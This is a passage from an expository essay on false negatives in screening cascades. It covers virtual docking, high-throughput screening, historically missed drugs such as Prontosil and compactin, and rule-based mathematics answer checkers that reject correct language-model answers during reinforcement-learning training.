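| Surflex-dock | 0.907 | 16.8 | 7 | 44% | 33% |
| ICM | 0.812 | 24.1 | 10 | 63% | 5% |

Surflex-dock has a much better AUC than ICM, but ICM puts more actives where a laboratory would find them.

### Where to set the threshold

The last column of the table comes from the predictiveness curve, which Empereur-mot and colleagues borrowed from clinical epidemiology to help screeners choose a threshold. They fit a logistic regression, which turns each score into a probability, and plot the estimated chance that a compound is active against its position in the ranking, from worst to best. If the scores are useless, the curve is flat at the overall fraction of compounds that are active, and if they are perfect, it stays at zero until the actives begin and then jumps to one.

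The curve shows what a cutoff discards as well as what it keeps. The area under the curve to the right of the cutoff, divided by the prevalence, is the estimated recall, and the same calculation for the area to the left gives the estimated false negative rate.

For AutoDock Vina, the curve rose steeply in the top 3.38% of the RXR list, and Empereur-mot and colleagues set the threshold there. The enrichment factor at that threshold was 21.39, which is consistent with finding 15 of the 20 known actives among 27 selected compounds. Even a threshold set where the curve bends would therefore have discarded a quarter of the known actives.

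ICM's curve was almost flat, and Empereur-mot and colleagues concluded that its scores could not be used to set a threshold for this protein. But about 63% of ICM's top 16 compounds were active, while the fitted curve predicted 5%. The logistic regression probably fits ICM's raw scores badly, since the ranking is clearly informative. A team could still have taken the top 16 by rank, and it should compare any fitted curve with the actual counts before trusting it.

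A threshold chosen on a test set may also fail in a library where actives are rarer. In *In silico Guided Drug Repurposing*, Alberca, Chuguransky and colleagues (2019) therefore calculated precision for a range of assumed prevalences. They were looking for existing drugs that block a malaria parasite enzyme, and chose a threshold that would give at least 20% precision if 1% of the library were active. A threshold that just met this target would give only 2.4% precision if 0.1% were active, according to the ratio rule from the drug-pipeline model. They tested four of the selected compounds, and two blocked the enzyme.

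### Why benchmarks can overstate recall

The active compounds in a benchmark are ones that earlier searches found. If every search so far has missed some kinds of active compound, the benchmark contains none of them, and a filter that would reject them all can still have perfect measured recall.

The inactive compounds cause a different problem. Alberca and colleagues took theirs from DUD-E, a widely used benchmarking tool that supplies decoys for each active. A decoy has similar physical properties to the active, such as weight, but a different structure, so it is unlikely to be active. This difference makes the test easier for any filter that looks for structural resemblance to known actives. In a real library, many inactive compounds look like actives and can push real actives below the cut. However, the decoys are only presumed inactive. If one is in fact active and a good filter ranks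 it highly, the measured precision falls.

Benchmarks with few actives also give imprecise results. AutoDock Vina's lead over ICM in the top 2% of the RXR list is one compound. In the earlier example, where the proxy kept 10 of 20 good answers, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is 27% to 73%. Results from larger sets can still be imprecise when the cut is strict. In one simulation in *The power metric*, with 100 actives among 10,000 compounds, the enrichment factor in the top 0.5% was 9.38 ± 4.04. Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022) write in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves* that researchers almost never consider this uncertainty before declaring one method better than another.

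Near-duplicates can hide the loss of whole families of compounds. Suppose 16 of the 20 good answers use the same method and the other four each use a different one. A proxy that passes the 16 and rejects the four has a recall of 80%, but keeps only one of the five methods. *Rocker*, which describes free software for calculating these scores, mentions correcting for this by weighting each active according to the size of its chemical series. If each of the five methods counts equally, recall falls to 20%.

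Whether near-duplicates are a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. Hagg and colleagues deliberately kept actives that resembled their reference compounds because they wanted to know whether a filter could use related compounds to find new ones. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of how a filter would handle actives unlike the reference compounds.

### Testing compounds from the whole ranking

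The recall of a real docking run is normally unknown, because nobody knows how many actives the library contains. In 2019, Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, estimated the number of actives for one protein by testing compounds with good, middling and bad docking scores.

Researchers docked 138 million compounds against the D4 dopamine receptor, using about one second of processor time for each, and tested 549 of them from 12 score bands. In the best bands, 22% to 26% of the tested compounds were active. The rate fell steadily as scores worsened past −65 (more negative scores are better), to 12% at −54 and zero at −43, and stayed at zero in the two worst bands.

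The group multiplied the fitted hit rate at each score by the number of library compounds with that score, then added the results to estimate a total of 453,000 actives, with a 95% range of 188,000 to 1,035,000. That is about 0.33% of the library, so the best-scoring compounds were enriched roughly 73 times. If a laboratory tested the top 100,000 compounds and 24% were active, it would find only 5% of the estimated total. Testing the top 1,000 at the same hit rate would find about 0.05%.

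Even these recall figures may be too high, because the estimate assumes that none of the worst-scoring compounds are active. The group tested 106 compounds in the three bands where it found no actives, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%. About 84 million compounds scored worse than −30, outside the tested range. If 0.5% of them were active, they would add about 420,000 actives and nearly double the total. The recall of Aletheia's verifier was similarly sensitive to a few good attempts among those it rejected.

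The group also checked what would be lost by docking only one representative of each family of similar compounds. The run was 22 times faster, but the representatives of 47 confirmed actives from the top 3,000 ranked on average 1.1 million places lower than the actives themselves. Only two of the original active scaffolds, the core structures that define such families, remained.

Later studies mostly support the link between score and hit rate. *Virtual screening validated*, a Substack post, describes the same laboratory's public database, which covers 11 targets, with 6.3 billion molecules docked and 3,729 tested. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (2026) compared a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. Hit rates rose with docking score, and the larger library produced more potent compounds, although the team tested only 34 compounds from the smaller one.

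Some libraries are now too large to dock in full. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026) describes a method that chooses which of 13.2 billion molecules to dock. When its developers stopped at an estimated 80% recovery of the molecules that docking would score highly, they kept 187 of 241 synthesized hits, or 77.6%. This is recall of docking's own choices. It does not count actives that docking itself would score badly. (A later section covers docking methods that come with statistical guarantees.)

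Larger libraries also contain more compounds that score well only because of flaws in the scoring function. *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, describes how Shoichet and collaborators used a second scoring function, FACTS, to find such compounds. They started with a virtual screen of 1.71 billion compounds against AmpC, a bacterial enzyme, and had already tested more than 1,400 of those compounds. FACTS disagreed with the original score on 268 of the tested compounds, of which 262 were inactive. Filtering with FACTS would have removed those 262, but also the six that showed some activity.

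The collaborators then tested 128 new compounds, including those that FACTS would have rejected. None of the 39 rejects was active, and 51 of the other 89 were. GBMV, a slower method, did worse and wrongly rejected nine true binders. The collaborators could compare how many true binders each filter rejected only because they had tested the rejects.

### The case for accepting false negatives

Smer-Barreto, Quintanilla and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of senolytics using machine learning*, argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives in early drug discovery, because each false positive adds to the cost of laboratory tests. They were looking for senolytics, drugs that kill the senescent cells involved in ageing and many diseases. They trained several models on 58 known senolytics and 2,465 compounds they assumed were not senolytic, and chose a model with few false positives,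 even though it missed many known senolytics.

The model selected 21 of 4,340 compounds, and three of them proved to be new senolytics. Its precision was therefore 14%, compared with about 70% in cross-validation, perhaps partly because senolytics were rarer in the new library. This is still a good result, and the team estimates that the approach cut screening costs several hundredfold. The other 4,319 compounds were not tested, so nobody knows how many senolytics were among them.

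Low recall matters less when the library is large. The estimated 453,000 D4 actives belong to more than 72,000 scaffold families. A filter with 5% recall would still pass over 22,000 actives, far more than a laboratory could use, and a project may need only a handful as starting points for further chemistry. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all of *M* interchangeable actives is (1 − recall)^*M*. At 5% recall, that is 0.6% for 100 actives but 60% for ten, so low recall is a much greater risk with a small library or a difficult protein.

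Fechner and colleagues add that some losses make no difference. They removed the half of a library least suited to their model, which considerably improved the ranking of the rest. Some of the removed compounds were active, but the model would have missed most of them anyway. When filters miss the same active compounds, a cascade loses fewer in total than it would if their errors were independent. The first filter's losses start to matter if the team later adopts a better model but keeps the old filter.

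Compounds from the same chemical class may not be interchangeable in a screen. *IspE Inhibitors Identified by a Combination of In Silico and In Vitro* (2012) reports a search for compounds that block the enzyme IspE. Virtual screening found a hit in a class called the aminothiazoles, but a laboratory screen of about 6,000 compounds found no hits in that class. The laboratory library contained 185 aminothiazoles, well above the 50 to 100 related compounds that chemists often consider enough. However, only 17 of them had the same two positions free as the original hit, and all 17 carried other chemical groups that the researchers predicted would fit the enzyme badly. The library may therefore have contained no aminothiazole that could have been this kind of hit.

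Actives also differ in quality. Among the 81 D4 compounds that Shoichet's group measured in detail, the concentration needed for binding varied by a factor of about 450. Follow-up work on one hit led to a compound that activated the receptor at 0.18 nanomolar. An earlier screen of 600,000 compounds had found a hit at 260 nanomolar, and three rounds of improvement brought it only to 4 nanomolar. That screen's library contained nothing similar to the 0.18 nanomolar compound. A team that wants the best compound therefore cannot treat the other 450,000 actives as substitutes.

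Hit rates do not measure how strongly the hits bind. Shoichet's group chose some of the top-ranked D4 compounds by eye and others by score alone. About 24% of each set were active, but 44% of the hits chosen by eye bound at concentrations below one micromolar, compared with 27% of those chosen by score.

False negatives can also affect later searches. Smer-Barreto and colleagues had to assume that their 2,465 negative examples were inactive, because researchers seldom publish negative results. If a team likewise assumes that the compounds its filter rejected are inactive, a model trained on those labels may learn to repeat the filter's mistakes.

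If a library is small enough, a team can run the expensive test on every compound and see what the cheaper filters would have discarded. Gerhard Klebe's group in Marburg used six methods to screen 361 fragments, very small compounds that serve as starting points for drugs, against the enzyme endothiapepsin. The group then examined all 361 by X-ray crystallography, which usually comes near the end of a cascade. Practical Fragments reports that crystallography found 71 binders. Of these, 31 were missed by all six other methods and another 21 were found by only one, so a cascade of any two of the six would have kept at most 19. Many of the 71 are weak binders, which crystallography could detect because it used very high concentrations, but the cascade would have lost strong binders too. Of the 21 most potent, three were missed by all six methods and seven were found by only one, so a two-method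 cascade would have kept at most 11.

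## Drugs that early tests missed or nearly missed

Several important drugs, and even whole classes of drug, failed a cheap test before anyone knew their value. In some cases, researchers later worked out why the test was wrong. Prontosil, the first drug to work against many common bacterial infections, did nothing to bacteria in a test tube. Compactin, the first statin, did not lower cholesterol in rats. The other two cases are whole screening programmes: a cancer screen that relied on mice with leukaemia, and the usual practice of testing each compound in a large library at a single concentration.

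### Prontosil

In 1927 the German chemical group IG Farben hired the pathologist Gerhard Domagk to test compounds related to its dyes against disease. The idea came from Paul Ehrlich, who had reasoned that if dyes stick to bacteria on a microscope slide, some dye might stick to bacteria in a patient and kill them. The chemists Fritz Mietzsch and Josef Klarer made hundreds of compounds for Domagk to test.

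*The use of historical controls and concurrent controls to assess*, a James Lind Library history of the early trials of these drugs, describes the decisive experiment. In December 1932, Domagk injected 26 mice with streptococci and gave 12 of them a single dose of a new red dye an hour and a half later. All 14 untreated mice died within four days, and all 12 treated mice survived. If the dye had done nothing and 12 mice would have survived anyway, the chance that those were exactly the 12 treated mice is about one in 9.7 million.

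The same dye, Prontosil, had no visible effect on streptococci in laboratory glassware. Scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found the reason (in 1935, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*). The body splits Prontosil into a part that makes it red and sulphanilamide, which acts on the bacteria. In the glassware the dye stayed whole, so it released no sulphanilamide.

Historians disagree about how close Domagk came to missing Prontosil. In the James Lind Library's account, he normally gave mice only the dyes that had worked in glassware, but he made an exception for Prontosil and never explained why. According to the Science History Institute's *Gerhard Domagk*, he believed that a drug works together with the immune system, so he put great weight on tests in living animals and was prepared to keep working on compounds that had failed in glassware. In 1931 one of those compounds,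 KL 695, was weakly active in mice. The chemists modified it, and 35 compounds later they had Prontosil.

The second account is more convincing because it explains why Domagk tried the mice and names an earlier compound that he had treated the same way. In that account, the laboratory never used the test tube as a strict filter, so the drug did not survive by luck, as it did in the first account. A laboratory that did use the test tube that way would have lost KL 695 and probably never have made Prontosil. The presentation speech for Domagk's Nobel Prize, *Physiology or Medicine 1939* (Svartz, 1939), does not help decide between the two accounts because it leaves out the test-tube failure.

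Puerperal fever, an infection that follows childbirth, killed ten of the last 38 women admitted with it to Queen Charlotte's Hospital in London before Prontosil became available, and three of the first 38 who received the drug. Leonard Colebrook, who led the work, worried that deaths might have fallen simply because the streptococcus had become less virulent, but later trials in other cities also found that the drugs worked.

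A chemist made sulphanilamide for a doctoral thesis in 1908, but nobody thought it important, and it was not recognised as a drug for more than 25 years. Because nobody had put it through a screen, this loss would not appear even in a perfect measurement of recall, which counts only the candidates that enter the cascade. Candidates that passed a cheap test could also be dropped. Hektoen International's *Sulfonamides* (2024) notes that in 1919 two researchers, Heidelberger and Jacobs, saw several related dyes kill bacteria in the test tube but took the work no further.

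### Compactin

In 1971, Akira Endo, a biochemist at the Japanese company Sankyo, began searching fungi for a substance that would block HMG-CoA reductase, the enzyme that controls how fast the body makes cholesterol. *A historical perspective on the discovery of statins* (Endo, 2010) explains that the standard test used a radioactive ingredient that was too expensive for thousands of samples, so his group used two cheaper tests in sequence. The first showed whether a fungal broth stopped rat-liver enzymes from turning acetate into cholesterol and similar substances. The second started from mevalonate, which HMG-CoA reductase produces partway through that process. A broth that worked in the first test but not the second probably blocked a step between acetate and mevalonate.

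After testing 3,800 strains, the group found citrinin, which lowered cholesterol in rats but damaged the kidneys and was too toxic to use. In 1973 it isolated compactin from a mould on rice from a Kyoto grain shop. Compactin blocked its target enzyme at extremely low concentrations, but when Sankyo's biologists fed it to rats for seven days in 1974, the animals' cholesterol did not fall. The rat test had missed the first of the statins, a class of drug that an estimated 30 million people were taking by 2010.

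Endo saw no hope of persuading the biologists to try other species. But Sankyo let him continue, and his group spent two years finding out what had gone wrong. A single dose did lower the rats' cholesterol between three and eight hours later. The liver then responded by making more of the enzyme. With repeated doses, the amount of enzyme rose eight- to tenfold and cancelled the drug's effect.

*Statins*, a review of these drugs, instead attributes the failure to rats' low levels of LDL, the "bad" cholesterol that statins reduce in people. This may have contributed, but Endo's explanation fits the experiments better, since cholesterol did fall for a few hours after a single dose. The choice of animal was therefore not the only problem, because a test that measured cholesterol five hours after one dose would have passed compactin in the same rats. But such a test would have been a poor filter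 in general, because patients take these drugs for years and it would also pass compounds whose effect soon wears off.

Endo's colleague Noritoshi Kitano, a pathologist at Sankyo, rescued compactin by agreeing in early 1976 to try it on the laying hens he kept for research. Their cholesterol fell by half within a month, a result Endo describes as unpublished. It also lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys, and Sankyo started a development project that August.

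Endo took part in the events he describes, and the similar account on the Lasker Foundation's site (2021) is also his, so their agreement adds little. But the rat result has independent support. The British company Beecham had found compactin in another mould at about the same time, as an antifungal agent. Beecham also saw no fall in cholesterol in rats, which, according to Endo, is why it could not develop the compound as a cholesterol drug.

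Further animal tests then threatened compactin. In 1977 toxicologists saw tiny crystals in the livers of rats on enormous doses and insisted that the crystals were toxic. It took nine months to show that they were harmless cholesterol. In 1980 Sankyo abandoned the drug for good, reportedly because dogs had developed lymphoma after two years on daily doses of 100 or 200 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Patients had responded to less than one milligram per kilogram a day. Doctors had begun treating a small group of patients in 1978 without Sankyo's approval, and by 1980 they had reported cholesterol reductions of about 30%.

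Merck stopped its trials of lovastatin, a compound very similar to compactin, when it heard rumours about the dogs. It resumed them after doctors reported good results in patients with severe disease. Merck's own long-term dog studies found no tumours, and lovastatin won US approval in 1987. Endo thinks Sankyo could have continued with compactin by testing lower doses. That is plausible, given lovastatin's success, but Endo had left Sankyo in 1978 and relied on personal communications for the details of the dog study. Nobody can now say whether the final rejection of compactin was a mistake, but the rat test was certainly wrong about its effect on cholesterol.

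### Mouse leukaemia and solid tumours

Until the 1980s, the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) screened potential cancer drugs in mice with one of two leukaemias, P388 or L1210, according to *Cell Culture Based in vitro Test Systems for Anticancer Drug Screening*. The tests were fairly cheap and gave stable, easily interpreted results, but they could not identify compounds that would work against solid tumours, such as those of the lung or colon. One likely reason is that these leukaemias grow fast and drugs reach their cells easily, whereas solid tumours often grow more slowly and drugs must penetrate them.

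*Cancer Cell Lines Are Useful Model Systems for Medical Research* dates the replacement project to 1986. Since 1990 the NCI has tested compounds on a panel of 60 human cell lines from leukaemia, melanoma and cancers of the lung, colon, brain, ovary, breast, kidney and prostate. The review gives the panel's capacity as up to 3,000 compounds a year. *Preclinical screening models in anticancer drug development* gives 10,000, closer to the NCI's early plans, and reports that only about 2% of compounds go on to mouse studies, which would be between 60 and 200 a year at those capacities.

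The evidence that the old screen lost good drugs is weaker than for Prontosil or compactin. Critics question the kind of compound the mice could identify, but they don't count the drugs lost. The best evidence would be a list of compounds that failed in leukaemic mice and later proved effective against solid tumours, but few researchers would have had a reason to pursue such a compound. *Cancer Cell Lines Are Useful Model Systems for Medical Research* credits the new panel with identifying paclitaxel, cisplatin and fludarabine, but none of these is an example. Cisplatin and paclitaxel predate the panel, since doctors were using cisplatin in the 1970s and chemists published the structure of paclitaxel in 1971. Fludarabine is a leukaemia drug. Cisplatin and paclitaxel do treat solid tumours, so the mouse-leukaemia era did produce some drugs for them.

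The new system can also miss useful drugs. It first tests each compound on three lines, one each from breast cancer, lung cancer and glioma (a brain tumour), and tests it on all 60 only if it slows the growth of at least one of the three. This rule loses fewer good compounds than requiring success on all three would. But none of the three is a leukaemia, so a drug that works only on leukaemia could now fail at the first step, as could one that works only on kidney or prostate cancer.

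Moving from live mice to cells in a dish also means that tests can miss drugs the body has to convert into an active form, as nearly happened with Domagk's discovery. Cyclophosphamide, a widely used cancer drug, has little effect on tumour cells in a dish because the liver has to convert it first.

### One concentration or seven

High-throughput screening uses robots to test large chemical libraries, sometimes of more than a million compounds. Laboratories usually test each compound once, at one concentration, and follow up those whose effect exceeds a threshold. Because they retest only these hits, they find the false positives but not the false negatives.

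Inglese, Auld and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative high-throughput screening*, tested 60,793 compounds against pyruvate kinase, an enzyme that helps cells produce energy, at seven or more concentrations each in 30 hours. For each compound they plotted effect against concentration, which shows whether the effect grows with the dose, as a real effect should. They classed 5,480 compounds as active. Of these, about 2,140 had a clear curve, complete or partial, and the rest acted only at or near the highest concentration.

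They then asked what a conventional screen would have found using only the results at 11 micromolar. They tried two common thresholds, three and six standard deviations above the library's average effect.

| | Looser threshold (effect of about 30%) | Stricter threshold (about 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds passed | 1,461 | 539 |
| False positives among them | 30 | 5 |
| Precision | 98% | 99% |
| Clear actives missed | 845 | 1,602 |
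| Share of clear actives missed | 40% | 75% |
| Share of rejects that were clear actives | 1.4% | 2.7% |

This screen missed two in every five clear actives at the looser threshold. A laboratory would still judge it excellent from the figures it normally sees, because almost every hit was real and the assay scored 0.87 on a standard quality measure with a maximum of 1. Inglese and colleagues expected noisier tests, such as those on living cells, to make more errors.

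The percentages depend on what counts as active. If the roughly 3,300 compounds that acted only near the top concentration are included, the looser threshold misses 74% of actives, not 40%. If only compounds with complete curves count, it misses about 20%, and the stricter threshold misses a little under half. Most of the missed compounds were therefore weak, and a chemist might not mind losing them. But some drugs act at low concentrations even though their maximum effect is small. In another test, on cells, Inglese and colleagues found that the steroid hydrocortisone worked at 20 nanomolar, a very low concentration, but never produced more than about a quarter of the full effect, so a 30% threshold would reject it at any dose.

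Even the full titration can be wrong, because the test measured pyruvate kinase indirectly. It used light from luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, and some of the compounds that reduced the light had blocked luciferase rather than pyruvate kinase. The 40% is the loss relative to a better version of the same test, and does not measure how many of the missed compounds could have become drugs.

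### What repeating a test can fix

Laboratories sometimes run a screen two or three times to reduce errors. Repeating the screen can recover a compound that failed by chance, but not one whose effect the test cannot detect.

| Reason for the miss | Example | Would repeating the same test help? | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary step is absent from the test | Prontosil | No | Infected mice |
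| The animal responds differently from people | Compactin | No | Hens, dogs or monkeys |
| The model represents only some forms of the disease | Drugs for solid tumours | No | Cells from many kinds of tumour |
| The concentration is too low for the compound | Probably most of the 845 | Hardly | A range of concentrations |
| Noise near the threshold | Resveratrol | Sometimes | Repeats or a range of concentrations |

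Beecham in effect repeated Sankyo's rat experiment and got the same misleading negative result. To an outsider, the two results would have looked like strong evidence that compactin did not work.

Resveratrol, a compound found in grapes, is the clearest example of noise affecting a screening result. Inglese and colleagues tested samples from independent sources at 2.3 micromolar. With a 50% threshold, one sample counted as active and another as inactive, although their full concentration-response curves were close together. When a compound is near the threshold, small differences in sample preparation or storage can decide the result.

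Averaging repeated tests helps only compounds whose true effect is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 30% effect and measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A compound with a true effect of 35% passes a single test 69% of the time, and averaging four tests raises this to 84%. But a compound with a true effect of 25% passes a single test 31% of the time, and averaging lowers this to 16% because it reduces the random error that the compound needs to pass. The laboratory could instead accept any compound that passes at least one of the four tests. The second compound would then pass 77% of the time, but roughly four times as many inactive compounds would pass by chance. Even under this rule, a compound with a true effect of 5% at the tested concentration would fail more than 97% of the time.

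Most of the 845 misses were probably not due to noise. Inglese and colleagues ran 1,120 compounds through the full titration three times, and the results agreed almost perfectly, so a second run at 11 micromolar would have recovered few of the missed compounds.

### The drugs nobody recovered

People learn of a false negative only if someone later shows that the drug works. If Endo's group had given up in 1974, Beecham's rat experiment would still look like a correct rejection of a mould product that does not lower cholesterol. Prontosil and compactin show that good tests can reject very good drugs, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the other rejected dyes and moulds would have worked, and hardly anyone went back to check.

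The recovered drugs are also unlikely to be typical of the lost ones. Endo had strong evidence from a different test that compactin blocked the right enzyme, so he had reason to doubt the results in rats. Prontosil's effect was so large that 26 mice were enough to reveal it. A drug that saved only one extra mouse in ten would probably have gone unnoticed in the same experiment. The famous recoveries may therefore make rejected drugs look better, and easier to recover, than they usually are.

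Of the four cases, only the pyruvate kinase screen gives a miss rate, because Inglese and colleagues fully tested every compound, including those the cheaper method would have rejected. The rate is for one enzyme, one library and one concentration.

### The case for fast, imperfect screens

High-throughput screening has produced important drugs, although it misses some active compounds and critics have blamed it for the drug industry's falling productivity. The HIV drug maraviroc and the cancer drug sorafenib both began as screening hits that chemists improved over several years. As with docking, a few good starting points can be enough. At the looser threshold, the single-concentration test would still have given Inglese and colleagues 1,431 real actives.

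Titration at seven concentrations also takes seven times as many plates as a conventional screen that uses the same type of plate. Inglese and colleagues calculate a ratio of only 1.75 because they compare titration on 1,536-well plates with a conventional screen on 384-well plates. A laboratory could instead use the titration plates to test about 425,000 compounds once each, including the original 60,793. If the added compounds were as promising as the originals, the looser threshold would find about 9,000 clear actives, compared with 2,140 from titrating the original library. But the laboratory would have to buy or make the extra compounds and retest about 10,000 hits, whereas titration makes most retesting unnecessary.

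Fast screening is therefore better when new compounds are cheap and any active compound will do. Titration is better when a library is small or hard to replace, or when the aim is to find the strongest compound. The most potent compound in the pyruvate kinase screen worked at 55 nanomolar, 200 times below the 11 micromolar used in the single test. At 11 micromolar, it could have looked much the same as a compound many times weaker.

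## Mathematics answer checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers are short programs that use hand-written rules to compare a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored reference answer. They rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. Testing each compound at a single concentration in the pyruvate kinase screen produced similar errors, giving few false hits but missing many of the clear actives. Developers also use rule-based checkers to train models, and wrongly rejecting a correct answer during training steers the model away from it.

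### From final answer to reward

The prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The checker extracts the contents of the box, tidies the notation and compares the result with the reference answer. The simplest checkers compare the two as strings of characters. Others also compare them as numbers, within a small tolerance, or use algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equal. The checker gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the reasoning before the box.

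In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, this verdict is the reward. Under the most common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose three of eight answers are correct. With a perfect checker, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. If the checker accepts only one of the three correct answers, that answer gets +2.65, and the other two get −0.38, the same as the five wrong ones. If it rejects all three, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

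Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give examples of correct answers that checkers reject:

| Reference answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° |
| The number of ways to choose 4 items from *n* | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 |
| (−∞, −5) | *k* < −5 |
| (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, +∞) | (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞) |
| Any odd number of participants | odd |
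| 6.46 | 84/13 days |

In the last row, the rejected answer is more accurate than the reference.

### 226,000 rejected answers

Xu and colleagues measured how often checkers reject correct answers on Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote four answers to each problem. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that had a boxed result. Two larger language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. These came from 40,000 of the 95,000 problems that had at least one rejected answer.

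Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one error, an answer with a missing part, so the true error rate in that group is probably below 3%. They did not hand-check the other 139,000 rejects, which at least one of the two models labeled wrong, so the count may have missed some correct answers. The count also depends on how strict the examiner is. The accepted differences include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which some teachers would mark wrong.

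The 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct (the false omission rate), although the abstract of *TinyV* describes it as a share of all the model's responses. The share of correct answers that were rejected (the false negative rate) was much lower. The model gave four answers to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000. If nearly all of those were correct, it rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The rate would be somewhat higher if many of the million answers had no box.

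The two rates can differ widely because the false omission rate depends on how often the model is right. A checker that rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones has a false omission rate of 9% when half the answers are correct (50 of 550 rejects), and 47% when nine in ten are (90 of 190). Rechecking rejects therefore becomes more worthwhile as models improve, even if the checker gets no worse.

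Xu and colleagues sorted the causes of these false rejections into seven classes, using a language model to label each problem. The most common cause was natural language in the reference or the model's answer, as in the "odd" example. Formatting, such as spaces and missing units, came second, and notation, such as intervals written as inequalities, came third. In one source, a set of Chinese school problems called CN_K12, more than half of the rejected answers were correct.

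### Recall by checker and dataset

To measure recall directly, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected answers from several models, and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the reference. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table gives the recall of three checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with a general science dataset in the last column.

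| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was at least 99% on the mathematics datasets and 98% on general science, where the VERL checker rejected about two-thirds of correct answers.

The study also shows that a checker's false omission rate can be a misleading guide to its false negative rate. Huang and colleagues included a baseline that guesses at random which of the Hugging Face checker's rejects are correct. The precision of these guesses, which on average equals the checker's false omission rate, was 24% on Math and 7% on DeepscaleR, although the checker's false negative rate was slightly lower on Math.

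Recall was also lower for stronger models. The Hugging Face checker averaged 92% on answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models and did better on answers from two weaker models. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because the rules often misjudge answers to problems that only the stronger models can solve.

### Rewrites with a known verdict

The figures so far rely on language models to decide which answers are correct. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoids this by rewriting the reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. If a checker rejects the rewritten answer, the rejection is certainly a false negative. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Some of the rewrites deliberately changed the meaning, to test for false positives. Xin did not count a rejection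 against a checker if nobody had claimed the checker could handle that form.

A simple string-based checker accepted 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Hugging Face's Math-Verify library accepted 79.9% with its default setting and 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions, and the two settings disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. A fourth checker, which tries exact, numerical and symbolic comparison in turn, accepted 87.3%. It never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or returned no verdict on the other 12.7%. A training system that scores a missing verdict as zero would still treat those answers as wrong.

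Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default setting. An answer that passed could fail when a full stop was added. These failures are much easier to fix than those caused by natural-language answers, which Xu and colleagues found to be the main problem.

The percentages show which forms of an answer a checker mishandles, but not how often models write those forms. Xin regards the percentages as a lower bound on the false negative rate for real answers, but Huang and colleagues' results do not support that. The same library rejected 5% to 12% of correct answers in their mathematics datasets, compared with 20% of Xin's rewrites.

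Xin also found that the fourth checker wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, but none when the reference answer was smaller, because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000.

### Rechecking the rejects

Xu and colleagues trained two models on 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers per problem, to see how false negatives affect training. In the early stages, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the two larger language models found none for only 35%. So three in ten of the problems for which Prime Verifier found no correct answer actually had at least one, and the model could learn nothing from them.

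The gap narrowed later in training, but on average about 20% of all answers were false negatives, a higher rate than across the whole collection. This may be partly because Xu and colleagues chose problems with low pass rates, and a problem can look hard because a checker keeps rejecting correct answers to it.

The proposed remedy is TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the boxed answer, and classifies the boxed answer as correct or incorrect. Rechecking makes sense here because 38.5% of the rejected answers are correct. It would be wasteful in most drug screens, where few rejects are good. TinyV added 6% to training time. A version that wrote out an analysis first performed about as well, but training with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

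| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier alone | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier alone | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Much of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues assembled because Prime Verifier fails on them. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The experiment also trained on problems with known false negatives, so a team with ordinary data would probably gain less. But Prime Verifier graded those three benchmarks, and it may have lowered the measured gain by rejecting correct answers.

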